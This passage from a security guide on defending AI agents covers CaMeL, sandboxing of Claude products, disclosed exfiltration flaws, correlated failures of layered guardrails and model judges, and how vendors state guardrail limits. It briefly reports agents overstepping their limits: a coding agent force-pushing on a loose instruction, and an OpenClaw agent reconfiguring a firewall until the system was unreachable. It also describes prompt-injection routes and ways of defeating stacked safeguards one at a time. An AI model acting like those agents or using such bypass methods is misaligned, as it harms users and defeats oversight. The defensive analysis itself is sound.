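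Across five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL used this route between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the route by making agents pass data separately from instructions, and after that no attack succeeded. The 0.2% figure does not reliably measure the danger, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt, and an attacker who knew about the route would target it.

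Foerster and colleagues note that CaMeL struggles when untrusted text determines which steps a task needs. This is a problem for the office assistant, which reads customers' emails to find out what to do. The firm would have to write plans in advance for the kinds of request it is willing to accept.

### Containers, sandboxes and virtual machines

Rules about tool calls can't check everything a shell command does. A single command can start a program that opens hundreds of files, but the policy engine receives only the command's text. An operating-system sandbox covers this case because the operating system applies the limits to every program inside the sandbox, whichever command started it.

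A virtual machine provides stronger separation because it is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program that takes over that operating system is still confined to the simulation. Egress control usually relies on a proxy, a program that relays network connections only to destinations on a list.

Anthropic uses a different arrangement for each of three products: the chat service claude.ai, which can also run code; Claude Code; and Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work.

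| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | In a temporary container on Anthropic's servers | On the user's computer, in an operating-system sandbox | In a virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What the code can reach | Files from that session | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, and no network by default | The folder the user selects and the agent's settings folder |
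| What the user has to judge | Nothing | Shell commands that need an exception | Nothing |
| Main drawback | No access to files on the user's computer | Relies on the user's expertise and attention | A whole virtual machine has to start |

A container is an isolated space for running programs on a shared machine. The one behind claude.ai disappears after the session, so an attacker who took it over would gain little. With this container, Anthropic mainly wants to protect its own servers and keep customers isolated from one another.

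Claude Code has to work on the developer's own files, so Anthropic cannot isolate it to the same degree. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command, so a planted instruction or a tired user's approval can let a command run without those restrictions. Anthropic accepts this risk because developers can usually understand the commands they approve.

Cowork's users often can't judge permission requests, so Anthropic uses a virtual machine as a fixed boundary instead of asking them. Passwords and keys stay in the host computer's password store and never enter the virtual machine. Users can also make a folder read-only, or let the agent edit files without deleting any.

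Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant an exception. But whenever the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop out of the virtual machine, so that only the code the agent runs stays inside. It also moved locally installed connectors out, partly because some need to communicate with other programs on the computer. Anthropic thinks moving the loop weakened security only minimally, since the virtual machine still confines the code. Moving the connectors weakened it more, because a compromised connector now runs outside the virtual machine like any other program the user has installed.

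### The failures that Anthropic disclosed

The flaws in Claude Code's start-up arose because the trust prompt, though it worked, appeared only after the project's settings had taken effect. Anthropic now advises developers to be as suspicious of a newly opened project as of a request from the internet.

In Cowork, by contrast, data could leave through an approved destination. The virtual machine could connect to Anthropic's servers because the product does not work without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account, using the attacker's access key. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on its list of approved destinations.

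Anthropic had regarded the list as a set of safe places, but it now treats each entry as permission to use everything reachable at that address, including file uploads to strangers' accounts. It fixed the flaw with a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that accepts only the access token issued to that machine. The proxy had to run there because Anthropic's servers can't tell a request from Cowork apart from a request from any other customer. Saltzer and colleagues' end-to-end argument applies because only the virtual machine's end of the connection had the information needed for the check.

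Singh and Srinivasa reproduced this kind of failure in a small experiment. Their coding agent had to upload a status report to an approved service, but it encountered planted instructions to include a secret. With a strict sandbox and no network, no attack did any harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set of tasks and 12 of 24 in another. Every failed run required an upload. When the researchers added a program outside the sandbox to send approved requests, both the uploads and the leaks resumed. They conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization".

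They then tried checking the contents. The first check blocked any upload that contained a complete line from the secret file. It blocked no legitimate work, but two attacks got past it by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. A stricter check, which accepted only one exact form of the report, stopped both test attacks but also blocked reports with harmless formatting differences. A version that ignored those differences accepted the legitimate reports and still blocked the attacks, though in only four runs. The tests used one model and the researchers' own tasks, so the counts are not estimates for real systems. The results suggest that a firm can control content well if it can specify exactly what an acceptable message looks like. The office firm could do this more easily for delivery dates than for free-form notes to a driver.

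The third problem Anthropic disclosed was a side effect of good isolation. Many companies install software that monitors their computers for suspicious activity. This software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so isolating the agent also hid its activity from the customer's security staff. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs, but these are available only after the event and cannot replace live monitoring.

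### The price of fixed limits

Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The agent asks less often because it can run commands freely within the sandbox's limits. The 84% figure measures interruptions, not attacks stopped. Fewer prompts may still help people who become less likely to refuse dangerous commands as the number of requests grows.

Somebody has to maintain the limits. Tallam and Miller warn that CaMeL needs a policy function for every tool, so a company with hundreds of tools may have duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend keeping the rules in one place and reusing common ones. CaMeL also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, because the planning model has to write code for results it will never read. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both of their benchmarks to get reasonable results.

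Small details of the code matter too. Cowork, for example, has to work out where a shortcut in the user's folder leads before it checks whether the agent may open it. Otherwise, a shortcut inside the permitted folder could give the agent access to a file outside it. Anthropic found that widely used components, such as the software that runs its virtual machines, held up well, and that the weak points were in its own code. In the Cowork case, however, the first proxy applied its list correctly, so better-tested software with the same list would have let the same files through.

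### Applying a rule and choosing the right one

A working deterministic control applies its rule unless someone bypasses or tampers with it, and in the best case this can be proved mathematically. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. A proof checked with the program Lean shows that data cannot affect results that its label bars it from affecting. The guarantee does not cover overrides that a programmer has written explicitly, or what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. An agent written in this language resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

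The proof takes the labels and policies as given. If a programmer labels a customer list as public, the software will correctly let the agent publish it. Microsoft's threat model lists this danger, a valid policy that permits too much, among the risks that remain when the toolkit works as designed.

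## How layers of defence combine and when they fail together

Defence in depth means using several controls so that one can stop or contain an attack that another has missed, such as one allowed by an overly permissive policy. NIST's glossary defines *defense-in-depth* as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to establish "variable barriers across multiple layers and missions of the organization". NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) adds that successive barriers should be of different kinds and that protection should not rely on a single one.

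The psychologist James Reason described the best-known model of layered defence in *Human error: models and management* (2000). Each layer is a slice of Swiss cheese, and the holes are its weaknesses. The holes open, close and move as people and equipment change, and an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. The model explains why an organisation with several imperfect defences has few accidents, but it gives no way to calculate how often the holes will line up. It also describes accidents, where nobody is looking for the holes as an attacker would.

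### Preventing, detecting and limiting damage

A layer can stop an attack, help people detect one that has succeeded, or limit the damage. NIST recommends that early layers prevent a loss where possible, and that later ones contain it or stop it from escalating.

If the office assistant's email filter misses 10% of prompt injections, and each one it misses exposes 10,000 customer records, the average loss is 1,000 records per attempt. Adding a second filter that independently misses 10% would reduce the average to 100. With only the original filter, a database limit of 50 records a day would reduce the average to five, because the limit applies even when nothing recognises the attack.

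However, the limit resets every morning, so an undetected attacker can take another 50 records the next day. The firm also needs a way to detect the leak. This can be hard because, according to Anthropic, the log shows only a successful, authorised call when a planted instruction makes an agent send data out. Staff can sometimes create a signal in advance. When Anthropic employees discussed a working attack prompt in their team chat, somebody pointed out that some internal agents read the chat. The team added a distinctive string of characters to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

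### What two layers miss together

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, the pair misses 10% of 10%, or 1%. This is the usual argument for adding layers. It assumes that an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other attack to get past the next.

That assumption fails if some attacks are harder to stop than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) calculates the effect for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. The same reasoning applies to guardrails. Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a layer from a randomly chosen team misses attack *x*, and let *μ*, the ordinary miss rate, be the average of *θ* over all attacks.

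1. Two teams that work separately will both miss attack *x* with probability *θ*(*x*) × *θ*(*x*), or *θ*(*x*)².
2. The pair's joint miss rate is therefore the average of *θ*² over all attacks.
3. The variance of *θ*, which measures how much difficulty differs between attacks, is by definition the average of *θ*² minus *μ*².
4. Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = *μ*² + variance of *θ*.

The calculation that assumes independence gives only *μ*². The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every attack is equally hard to stop. So two teams working separately can still build layers that fail together, because both teams find the same attacks hard to stop.

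For example, suppose 90% of attacks are easy to detect and 10% are hard, and each of two layers misses 1% of the easy attacks and 91% of the hard ones. Each layer misses 10% of attacks on average (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91%). The squared mean is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0729, so the pair misses 8.3% of attacks, about eight times the 1% it would miss if the layers failed independently. An attacker who discovers the hard attacks and uses only those succeeds 83% of the time (0.91²).

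If the other layer is instead weak against a different tenth of attacks, it still misses 10% overall, but each layer misses only 1% of the attacks that the other is weak against.

| Pair of layers, each missing 10% | Both miss, on average | Both miss, on the attacks that work best |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks equally hard for both | 1% | 1% |
| Weak on the same tenth | 8.3% | 82.8% |
| Weak on different tenths | 0.2% | 0.9% |

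The last pair does better than independent layers would. Eckhardt and Lee's formula does not cover this pair because it uses the same *θ* for both layers. Littlewood and Miller later generalised the model to teams that work in different ways. In their version, the variance becomes a covariance, which measures whether attacks that are hard for one layer are also hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative.

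A firm with test results for two layers on the same attacks can use an equivalent formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) give in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* If the layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the attacks and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the pair misses

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When both layers are weak on the same tenth of attacks, *ρ* is 0.81. Adding the second layer still lowers the miss rate from 10% to 8.3%, so the correlation reduces the layer's benefit but does not eliminate it. Adding a layer never increases the number of missed attacks if any layer can block an action on its own and no layer alters what the others receive.

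Eckhardt and Lee showed that when programs settle disagreements by majority vote, adding more programs can make the system worse. For example, if 60% of the available model judges would miss a certain attack, one judge chosen at random misses it 60% of the time, but a majority vote of three misses it 64.8% of the time. Even when adding programs helps, it may help far less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, it takes 17 programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if their failures were independent.

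### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how much difficulty varies in practice. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs.

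Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the orders the points could be in. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer made some of them too.

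Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this application and do not argue that several versions are useless. The result still matters for guardrails. The programmers had not copied one another and had no common supplier, but they made the same mistakes because they were solving the same problem.

Studies of antivirus software are more encouraging. In work published in 2009 and 2011, Ilir Gashi, Peter Bishop and colleagues ran 1,599 malware samples through 32 antivirus products and found significant gains from using two products instead of one. This is plausible because antivirus companies collect samples separately and release updates at different times, so one product may recognise a file before another does. However, the samples were already in circulation. An attacker targeting a particular pair of products could test a new file against both before sending it.

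### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many guardrails are language models trained on similar data with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

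Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. A firm that replaces both its agent and its guardrail with the most accurate models on the market may therefore end up with two models that make more of the same errors.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A guardrail that either allows or blocks an action has only one way to miss an attack, so two guardrails that miss the same attack always make the same error. The finding is evidence of shared misconceptions, but it doesn't show how often two guardrails would miss the same attack.

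In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

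This is a problem for a guardrail model that resembles the agent it checks. When no attacker is involved, an agent usually proposes a harmful action because its model has wrongly judged the action acceptable. The harmful actions that reach the guardrail are therefore usually ones that a similar model has already misjudged. In the worked example, a layer that misses 10% of all attacks misses 83% of those that got past another layer weak against the same tenth of attacks. A guardrail could likewise do well on a general test and still approve most of its own agent's mistakes. For instance, Claude Code's agent and classifier both took "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push. One case can't establish that errors are correlated, but a firm can measure the correlation in its own system by testing the guardrail on harmful actions its agent has proposed.

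### Rules and model judges on the same actions

The most direct evidence for agents comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026). Yang collected 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which a guardrail should block. One of the five layers was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for suspicious patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

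The rules alone missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, and one Claude judge alone missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4% of the harmful actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. With two Claude judges that each missed 10.5%, independent errors would let about six actions (1.1%) past both, but 29 (5.2%) got through.

Yang converts results like these into an equivalent number of independent layers. One layer misses 10.5% and two independent layers would miss 1.1%, so a pair that misses 5.2% is equivalent to about 1.3 layers. In the table, a judge that refers an action to a human counts as having missed it.

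| Pair | Worth in independent layers |
|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 1.22 to 1.32 |
| A DeepSeek judge with one of the other judges | 1.26 to 1.34 |
| The OpenAI judge with a Claude judge | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| The rules with one of the four main judges | 1.86 to 2.09 |

Using judges from different companies helped little or not at all. Replacing one judge with a different kind of control helped much more, probably because pattern rules and language models tend to misjudge different actions.

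The test didn't include harmful actions adapted to evade the layers, and an attacker who knew the 174 patterns could write an action that matches none of them. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but had too little data to establish that they were independent. The rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in one part of the collection, which covered cloud services the rules weren't written for. On a separate set of risky commands from another research team, every layer missed most cases, and the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

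The results also depend on whether a referral to a human counts as a miss. The OpenAI judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human. It missed 1.4% if those referrals count as catches, and 9.8% if they count as misses. The lower figure is right only if somebody reads the referrals and refuses them, but Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer than one in seven clearly dangerous commands.

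Alotaibi and Ahmed measured correlation using attacks that did adapt. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna, an older open language model, and optimised attacks against each one separately. The unprotected model could be made to comply with some harmful requests more easily than others, and these differences explained 71% of the correlation among pairs of safeguards that did not include a classifier model. They correspond to the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

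Five of the seven layers also made no measurable difference. Of the other two, a classifier reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, and a method that queries the model on several altered copies of the prompt reduced it to 65%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to another kind of attack, the success rate against the classifier rose to 19%, even though that attack used only a thirtieth of the computing budget. They conclude that a layer's strength and its independence from other layers depend on the attacker and the model.

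Layers that work differently can still fail together if they share an assumption. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving OpenClaw, an agent that people control through messaging apps. A user asked for a basic security check, and the agent changed the firewall and restarted services until nobody could reach the system. Each step seemed reasonable given the one before, so a filter, a rule and a clerk that each examine a single step could all approve the sequence. This is a common-mode failure, in which several controls fail to the same attack or mistake because they share a weakness. The office assistant's coverage table has another example in the column for edited settings, where one intruder could disable all five controls.

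### The case against more layers

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to a nuclear site may make it less secure. A new guard may be a thief's accomplice, guards may do less when they expect colleagues to cover for them, and managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks. If each guard has a 1% chance of being an accomplice, a site with 20 guards has about an 18% chance of employing at least one.

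In software, too, every added layer is more code that can contain a flaw, and many layers need access to the data they protect. Whoever takes over a filter that scans all the office assistant's email can read that email. If the filter is a language model, a planted instruction might also manipulate it. Knight and Leveson mention that redundancy can make even hardware less reliable, because there are more parts to fail.

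An extra layer can also give people a reason to be careless. Knight and Leveson report that some advocates of combining several programs thought each program would not need to be as reliable. One suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. Similarly, a developer might give the office assistant wider database access because a clerk approves its posts, and the clerk might approve them quickly because a filter has already scanned the email.

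Layers can also hide problems. NIST warns that poorly designed lines of defence have concealed dangerous conditions from the people operating a system. Claude Cowork's virtual machine, for example, had the side effect of keeping customers' security software from monitoring the agent.

The most predictable drawback of adding layers is more false refusals. If any layer can block an action, a harmless action has to get past all of them. Five independent layers that each wrongly block 2% of harmless actions would together block 9.6%. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from the individual safeguards that their whole stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Correlation between layers' errors increases missed attacks but reduces total false refusals, so a firm should want its layers to miss different attacks but wrongly block the same harmless actions. Using varied layers also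 costs money, and NIST acknowledges that it may cost more than it is worth.

Adding a layer does not always multiply an attacker's work. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 study in which McKenzie and colleagues defeated a series of safeguards by breaking them one after another. Suppose one phrasing in 100 gets past a filter, and one choice of recipient in 100 gets past the rule behind it. An attacker who has to guess both at once may need about 10,000 attempts, but one who can tell which layer refused can solve the two parts separately in about 200.

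Some of these objections have good answers. A layer does not always need broad access; a daily limit inside the database, for example, requires no new program that reads email. A firm can also build layers from established components, which held up better for Anthropic than its own code did. To make it harder to attack the layers one at a time, a firm can alert staff after repeated refusals and return the same refusal message whichever layer blocked the action. However, identical messages make it harder for an honest agent to correct itself, because they do not explain the refusal.

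Carelessness is harder to prevent, but Sagan's point about guards applies only partly to software. A filter doesn't become less strict when another is added, although the people who maintain it may become less careful. A firm can set each layer's target as if the other layers didn't exist, and can occasionally test whether the clerk refuses a fake dangerous request.

The objections are most convincing against layers that a firm adds without knowing what they will catch, and much weaker against a layer that covers a known gap. For example, without network and file controls, nothing would have reliably stopped the phishing prompt that Anthropic tested on its own staff.

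### Choosing a layer by the gap it fills

A layer's miss rate is a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers. Yang tested extending the pattern rules to cover cloud services. This cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the existing judges would have caught all the additional harmful actions anyway. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions, caught two or three that a group of three judges had missed.

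The useful measure of a new layer is how many attacks it would stop that get past the existing ones. Yang calculated this for adding either the fourth judge or the rules to each of the four possible groups of three judges. When referrals to a human counted as misses, the fourth judge caught between 0 and 13 additional harmful actions, and the rules caught between 17 and 28. The rules' advantage was smaller when referrals counted as catches. In three of the groups, the rules caught three additional harmful actions and the fourth judge caught none. In the other group, the rules caught 22 and the fourth judge caught 21.

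For the office assistant, the firm can start with the failures its current controls don't prevent, then look for a control that works in a different place or uses different information.

| Gap | Added layer | Job | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief can use a copied database key from home | The database accepts the key only from the assistant's computer | Prevent | An intruder who controls that computer |
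| A planted instruction makes the assistant look up customers one at a time | The database limits the assistant to 50 customers a day | Limit damage | The first 50 records each day |
| An intruder edits the guardrail settings | A separate system alerts a manager to every change | Detect | Anything the intruder does before the manager responds |
| The assistant posts payment details to the delivery channel | The assistant works from a copy of the records without payment details | Prevent | Other private details, such as home addresses |

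None of these layers relies on recognising malicious wording, so a cleverly worded email does not weaken them all at once. A second email filter would help with only some of these gaps, and would probably miss many of the same emails as the existing filter. The firm should still check the new layers for shared weaknesses. For example, if one administrator password controls both the database limit and the alerts, someone who steals it can switch off both.

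The choice of defences also depends on the type of attacker. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest lists of approved sources and narrow privileges against someone who plants text on web pages. Against an insider with access to settings, they recommend dividing duties between people and keeping audit logs.

Anthropic advises containing an agent through its environment before trying to steer the model, because fixed limits still apply when a judgement is wrong. Tight limits may be impractical when an agent needs broad access to a developer's own computer, and the defence then has to rely more on a classifier. Starting with containment is therefore a sensible default for firms that can restrict the agent without stopping it from doing its job.

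After adding a layer, the firm should test the whole stack against attackers who know how it works and on a sample of ordinary tasks. It can then switch off one layer at a time in a test environment and count how many more attacks succeed. If removing a layer makes no difference, the firm should check that the tests included the attacks the layer was meant to stop. For example, a limit on daily lookups will seem useless if every test ends after one lookup. If the tests did include those attacks, the firm may be better off removing the layer to avoid its cost and false refusals.

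## What a statement of a guardrail's limits should contain

To choose a security layer that fills a gap, a firm must know what its existing controls miss. Testing reveals some gaps but can't cover everything, so buyers also rely on what the maker publishes. A statement of limits is a published description of what a guardrail protects, under which assumptions, and what it does not protect. Two models from ordinary computer security are Microsoft's rules about which Windows flaws it repairs and the documents that makers write when they submit a product for evaluation under an international standard.

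### Which Windows flaws Microsoft intends to repair

When someone reports a flaw in Windows, Microsoft asks whether the flaw defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to need a security update. If both are true, Microsoft intends to release an update or guidance. Otherwise, it normally considers fixing the flaw only in a later version of Windows.

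The answer to the first question depends on a published list, which sorts the parts of Windows into four groups.

| Group | Number listed | Example and its goal | Does Microsoft intend to repair a bypass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security boundaries | 10 | User boundary: one user cannot read or change another's data without authorisation | Yes |
| Security features with a firm goal | 9 | BitLocker: nobody can obtain the encrypted data on a device that is turned off | Yes |
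| Defence-in-depth features | 16 | User Account Control: no unwanted system-wide changes without an administrator's consent | Not by default |
| Parts that people often mistake for boundaries | 3 | Windows Server Containers: separate resources for programs that share one operating-system core | No, unless the flaw also breaks a listed boundary |

Anything the list leaves out is not a boundary. This default is sensible because a reader who finds nothing about a component will assume too little protection, which is safer than assuming too much.

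Microsoft does not promise to repair its defence-in-depth features because an attacker who bypasses one usually still needs to find a flaw in a real security boundary or trick somebody. The criteria also cover dependencies. Microsoft does not promise to repair Shielded Virtual Machines, which are meant to protect a customer's data from a malicious administrator, because they rely on two other protections that carry no such promise. A guardrail that relies on a language model's judgement has a similar dependency.

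User Account Control (UAC) shows why the list of features mistaken for boundaries is useful. UAC is the Windows prompt that asks for consent before a program uses administrator powers, so it looks like a boundary. According to Softpedia, Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich found that even some of Microsoft's own security staff believed the company guaranteed features like UAC.

The label also affects whether a reported bypass gets fixed. Google Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, recounts that Microsoft stopped prioritizing fixes for UAC bypasses once it had reclassified UAC as a mere feature. Microsoft later built a successor, Administrator Protection, and called it a "new security boundary". A researcher at Google Project Zero (2026) found nine ways around it, and Microsoft fixed all nine. The comparison is imperfect, because Microsoft made some of the fixes before the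 official release, when changes are easier. Still, a firm that relied on UAC had no reason to expect similar fixes.

The criteria have weaknesses too. Their latest listed revision, from October 2024, does not mention Administrator Protection, so the new boundary does not count as one under Microsoft's own default rule. Microsoft also commits only to repairs that are "commercially reasonable" and reserves the right to make exceptions. And the criteria give no failure rates for the defence-in-depth features, which a firm would need to decide how far to rely on them.

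### Assumptions and duties in a security target

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. The maker writes a document called a security target, and evaluators check the product against it. *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a guide from the security consultancy atsec, advises writing the security target for users and relying as little as possible on documents they may not have.

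Common Criteria (2022) defines a threat as a harmful action that a threat agent performs on an asset. Threat agents include hackers, ordinary users, computer processes and accidents, so the definition also covers harm without an attacker. For the office assistant, one threat would be an outsider (the threat agent) using an email to make the assistant disclose (the action) customer records (the asset).

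The maker then lists assumptions about the product's surroundings, for example that users will not write down their passwords. Next, the maker sets objectives for the product and for its environment. The office assistant's guardrail might have to refuse any query that covers more than one customer, while the firm has to keep the assistant from accessing the settings. Finally, the maker has to match every threat with at least one objective that deals with it, give a reason for every objective, and argue that meeting the objectives would be enough.

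Linking each threat to a control exposes gaps that a list of features would hide. If the office firm lists a stolen database key as a threat, it also has to record which control deals with it, and a blank entry shows that none does.

A reader should check the assumptions first, because evaluators treat them as true without testing them. To limit abuse, the standard allows assumptions only about the environment, not the product, and evaluators may object to unrealistic ones. But a component that evaluators cannot examine counts as part of the environment, and the security target then requires the environment to ensure that the component works as intended. The maker of an agent guardrail could treat the language model this way. The product might then pass its evaluation on the condition that the model never obeys a planted instruction, which is what the buyer is worried about.

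The maker also chooses which threats to list. The standard takes the list as given and warns that the value of an evaluation depends heavily on the list's quality. "Countering" a threat can mean removing it, making it less likely or reducing its consequences, which in the standard's examples includes making backups and buying insurance. A buyer who reads that a product counters data theft needs to know which of these the maker means.

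### Ten elements and the errors they prevent

Microsoft's criteria show how to separate promises from best efforts and define a repairable flaw. Common Criteria adds the asset, the attacker, the assumptions and the division of duties. Given the AI guardrail failures described so far, a statement of a guardrail's limits should also cover where the control acts, how often it misses attacks, and what happens when it stops working.

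| Element | Error that it prevents |
|---|---|
| The asset and the property protected | Assuming that a control that keeps records secret also keeps them correct |
| The attacker | Relying on a defence against outsiders to stop an employee |
| The point of enforcement | Assuming that the control also checks actions that take another route |
| What the control trusts, including its configuration | Leaving the settings where the agent can edit them |
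| Promise or best effort | Treating a filter as if it were a wall |
| The measured miss rate, with the test set, number of attempts and date | Applying a result for old or easy attacks to a persistent attacker |
| Attack classes not covered | Taking silence for protection |
| Behaviour on failure | Believing that the control still works after it has stopped |
| The control that fills each gap | Leaving a gap open because each team thinks another has closed it |
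| What counts as a vulnerability | Waiting for a repair that the maker never intended to make |

A vendor can state in a few sentences where its guardrail is enforced. GitHub explains that the firewall limiting its Copilot coding agent's network access covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool. The firewall does not cover Model Context Protocol tool servers or programs that run during set-up, and a sophisticated attack may bypass it. GitLab discloses that its rules for agent tools apply in a developer's editor but not in its automated build system, so a company that tested the rules only in the editor would get the wrong impression of its unattended agents.

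A miss rate needs more context than makers usually give, including the number of attacks tested and the date of the test. CloneGuard's *Limitations*, a page about a scanner for prompt injection, reports that 16.7% of attacks written by Claude to evade the scanner got past it, but not how many attacks there were. If one of six attacks succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 64%. If 50 of 300 did, the range would narrow to about 13% to 21%. The figure also has no date, so readers can't tell whether the attacking model was recent. The page gives more context for false alarms, explaining that the developers checked those rates only on coding sessions and that rules for browsing or financial agents are experimental.

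Deciding what counts as a vulnerability is harder for AI products than for Windows, because nobody knows how to stop every prompt injection. Microsoft therefore grades prompt injections in its AI products by their results. An injection is critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything, and one grade lower if the user has to click something first. This approach suits a guardrail well because customers care about leaked records, not whether a filter misread an email.

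### Observations that would refute a claim

A maker can include all ten elements and still word the statement too loosely for anything to prove it wrong. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that much security advice has this problem. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a successful attack may not have happened yet.

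Let *S* be the set of systems that will never suffer a breach, and *G* the set of systems that use a certain guardrail. A maker might make either of two claims:

- The guardrail is sufficient: *G* ⊆ *S*, so every system that uses it is secure. One breach of a system in *G* refutes this claim.
- The guardrail is necessary: *S* ⊆ *G*, so every secure system uses it. To refute this claim, somebody would have to find a secure system without the guardrail. Since nobody can observe that a system is secure, no observation can refute it.

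No evidence can therefore disprove the claim "No company can deploy agents safely without our product." Herley worries more that such claims accumulate, because a new attack can always justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify dropping one. For example, using a different password for every account protects the other accounts when a thief steals one password. Someone who treats this as necessary for 100 accounts with strong random passwords has to remember the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

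The more modest claim that a guardrail "improves security" can also be impossible to disprove. If firms with the guardrail suffer as many leaks as firms without it, the maker can reply that the guardrail is a second line of defence and the first never failed, that attackers found an easier route, or that leaks are so rare that detecting a difference would take millions of users. Any of these replies may be correct, but a maker who can always use one of them has not made a testable prediction.

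Herley recommends stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. The maker of the office assistant's filter could claim that the assistant obeys fewer of the instructions testers plant in emails when the filter is on than when it is off. If a large enough test finds no difference, the claim is false. The conditions have to be precise, because "a sufficiently motivated attacker" can always be reinterpreted to mean someone more motivated than the last attacker.

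A statement of limits should include, for each promise, the observation that would refute it. One counterexample refutes a firm promise. A miss rate varies by chance from one test to the next, so the maker should set in advance the threshold above which it will withdraw the figure. When a counterexample appears, the maker should revise the claim as well as the product. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends that security claims develop in this way, as scientific theories do.

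For a claim about the guardrail to be useful, the observation that would refute it has to concern an asset the firm cares about. A promise that the guardrail will refuse any query containing the word "banana" is easy to refute, but it protects nobody.

### Microsoft's limitations page and a smaller project's

Microsoft introduced its Agent Governance Toolkit as the first to "address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks". OWASP is a non-profit group that catalogues software security risks. In the announcement, Microsoft matched each risk with a part of the toolkit. It matched goal hijacking, where an attacker redirects an agent, with a classifier that judges the agent's intent.

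Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* claims less than the announcement. It says that the toolkit does not detect planted instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning, and does not connect a series of permitted actions that add up to a leak. The two documents do not strictly contradict each other, because "address" can mean any amount of protection. That vagueness also means no observation could refute the announcement, whereas a test could refute a claim that the toolkit blocks a certain share of hijacking attempts.

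The limitations page mixes security gaps with product notes across its twelve entries. Three entries describe the toolkit's speed, how much of it a small project needs, and its independence from Microsoft's cloud. These may interest a buyer, but they don't describe what an attacker could get past. Other entries describe real gaps. An agent can keep the password for one task while working on the next, so an attacker who takes over the agent gets access that the current task doesn't need. The toolkit also doesn't check whether a document that an agent retrieves is confidential.

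The mixture makes it easy to overlook the last entry, which looks like a compatibility note. Versions of the toolkit for different programming languages give agents identifiers with different prefixes. A rule written for one prefix does not match agents with the other, so it could miss some of the agents it is meant to block.

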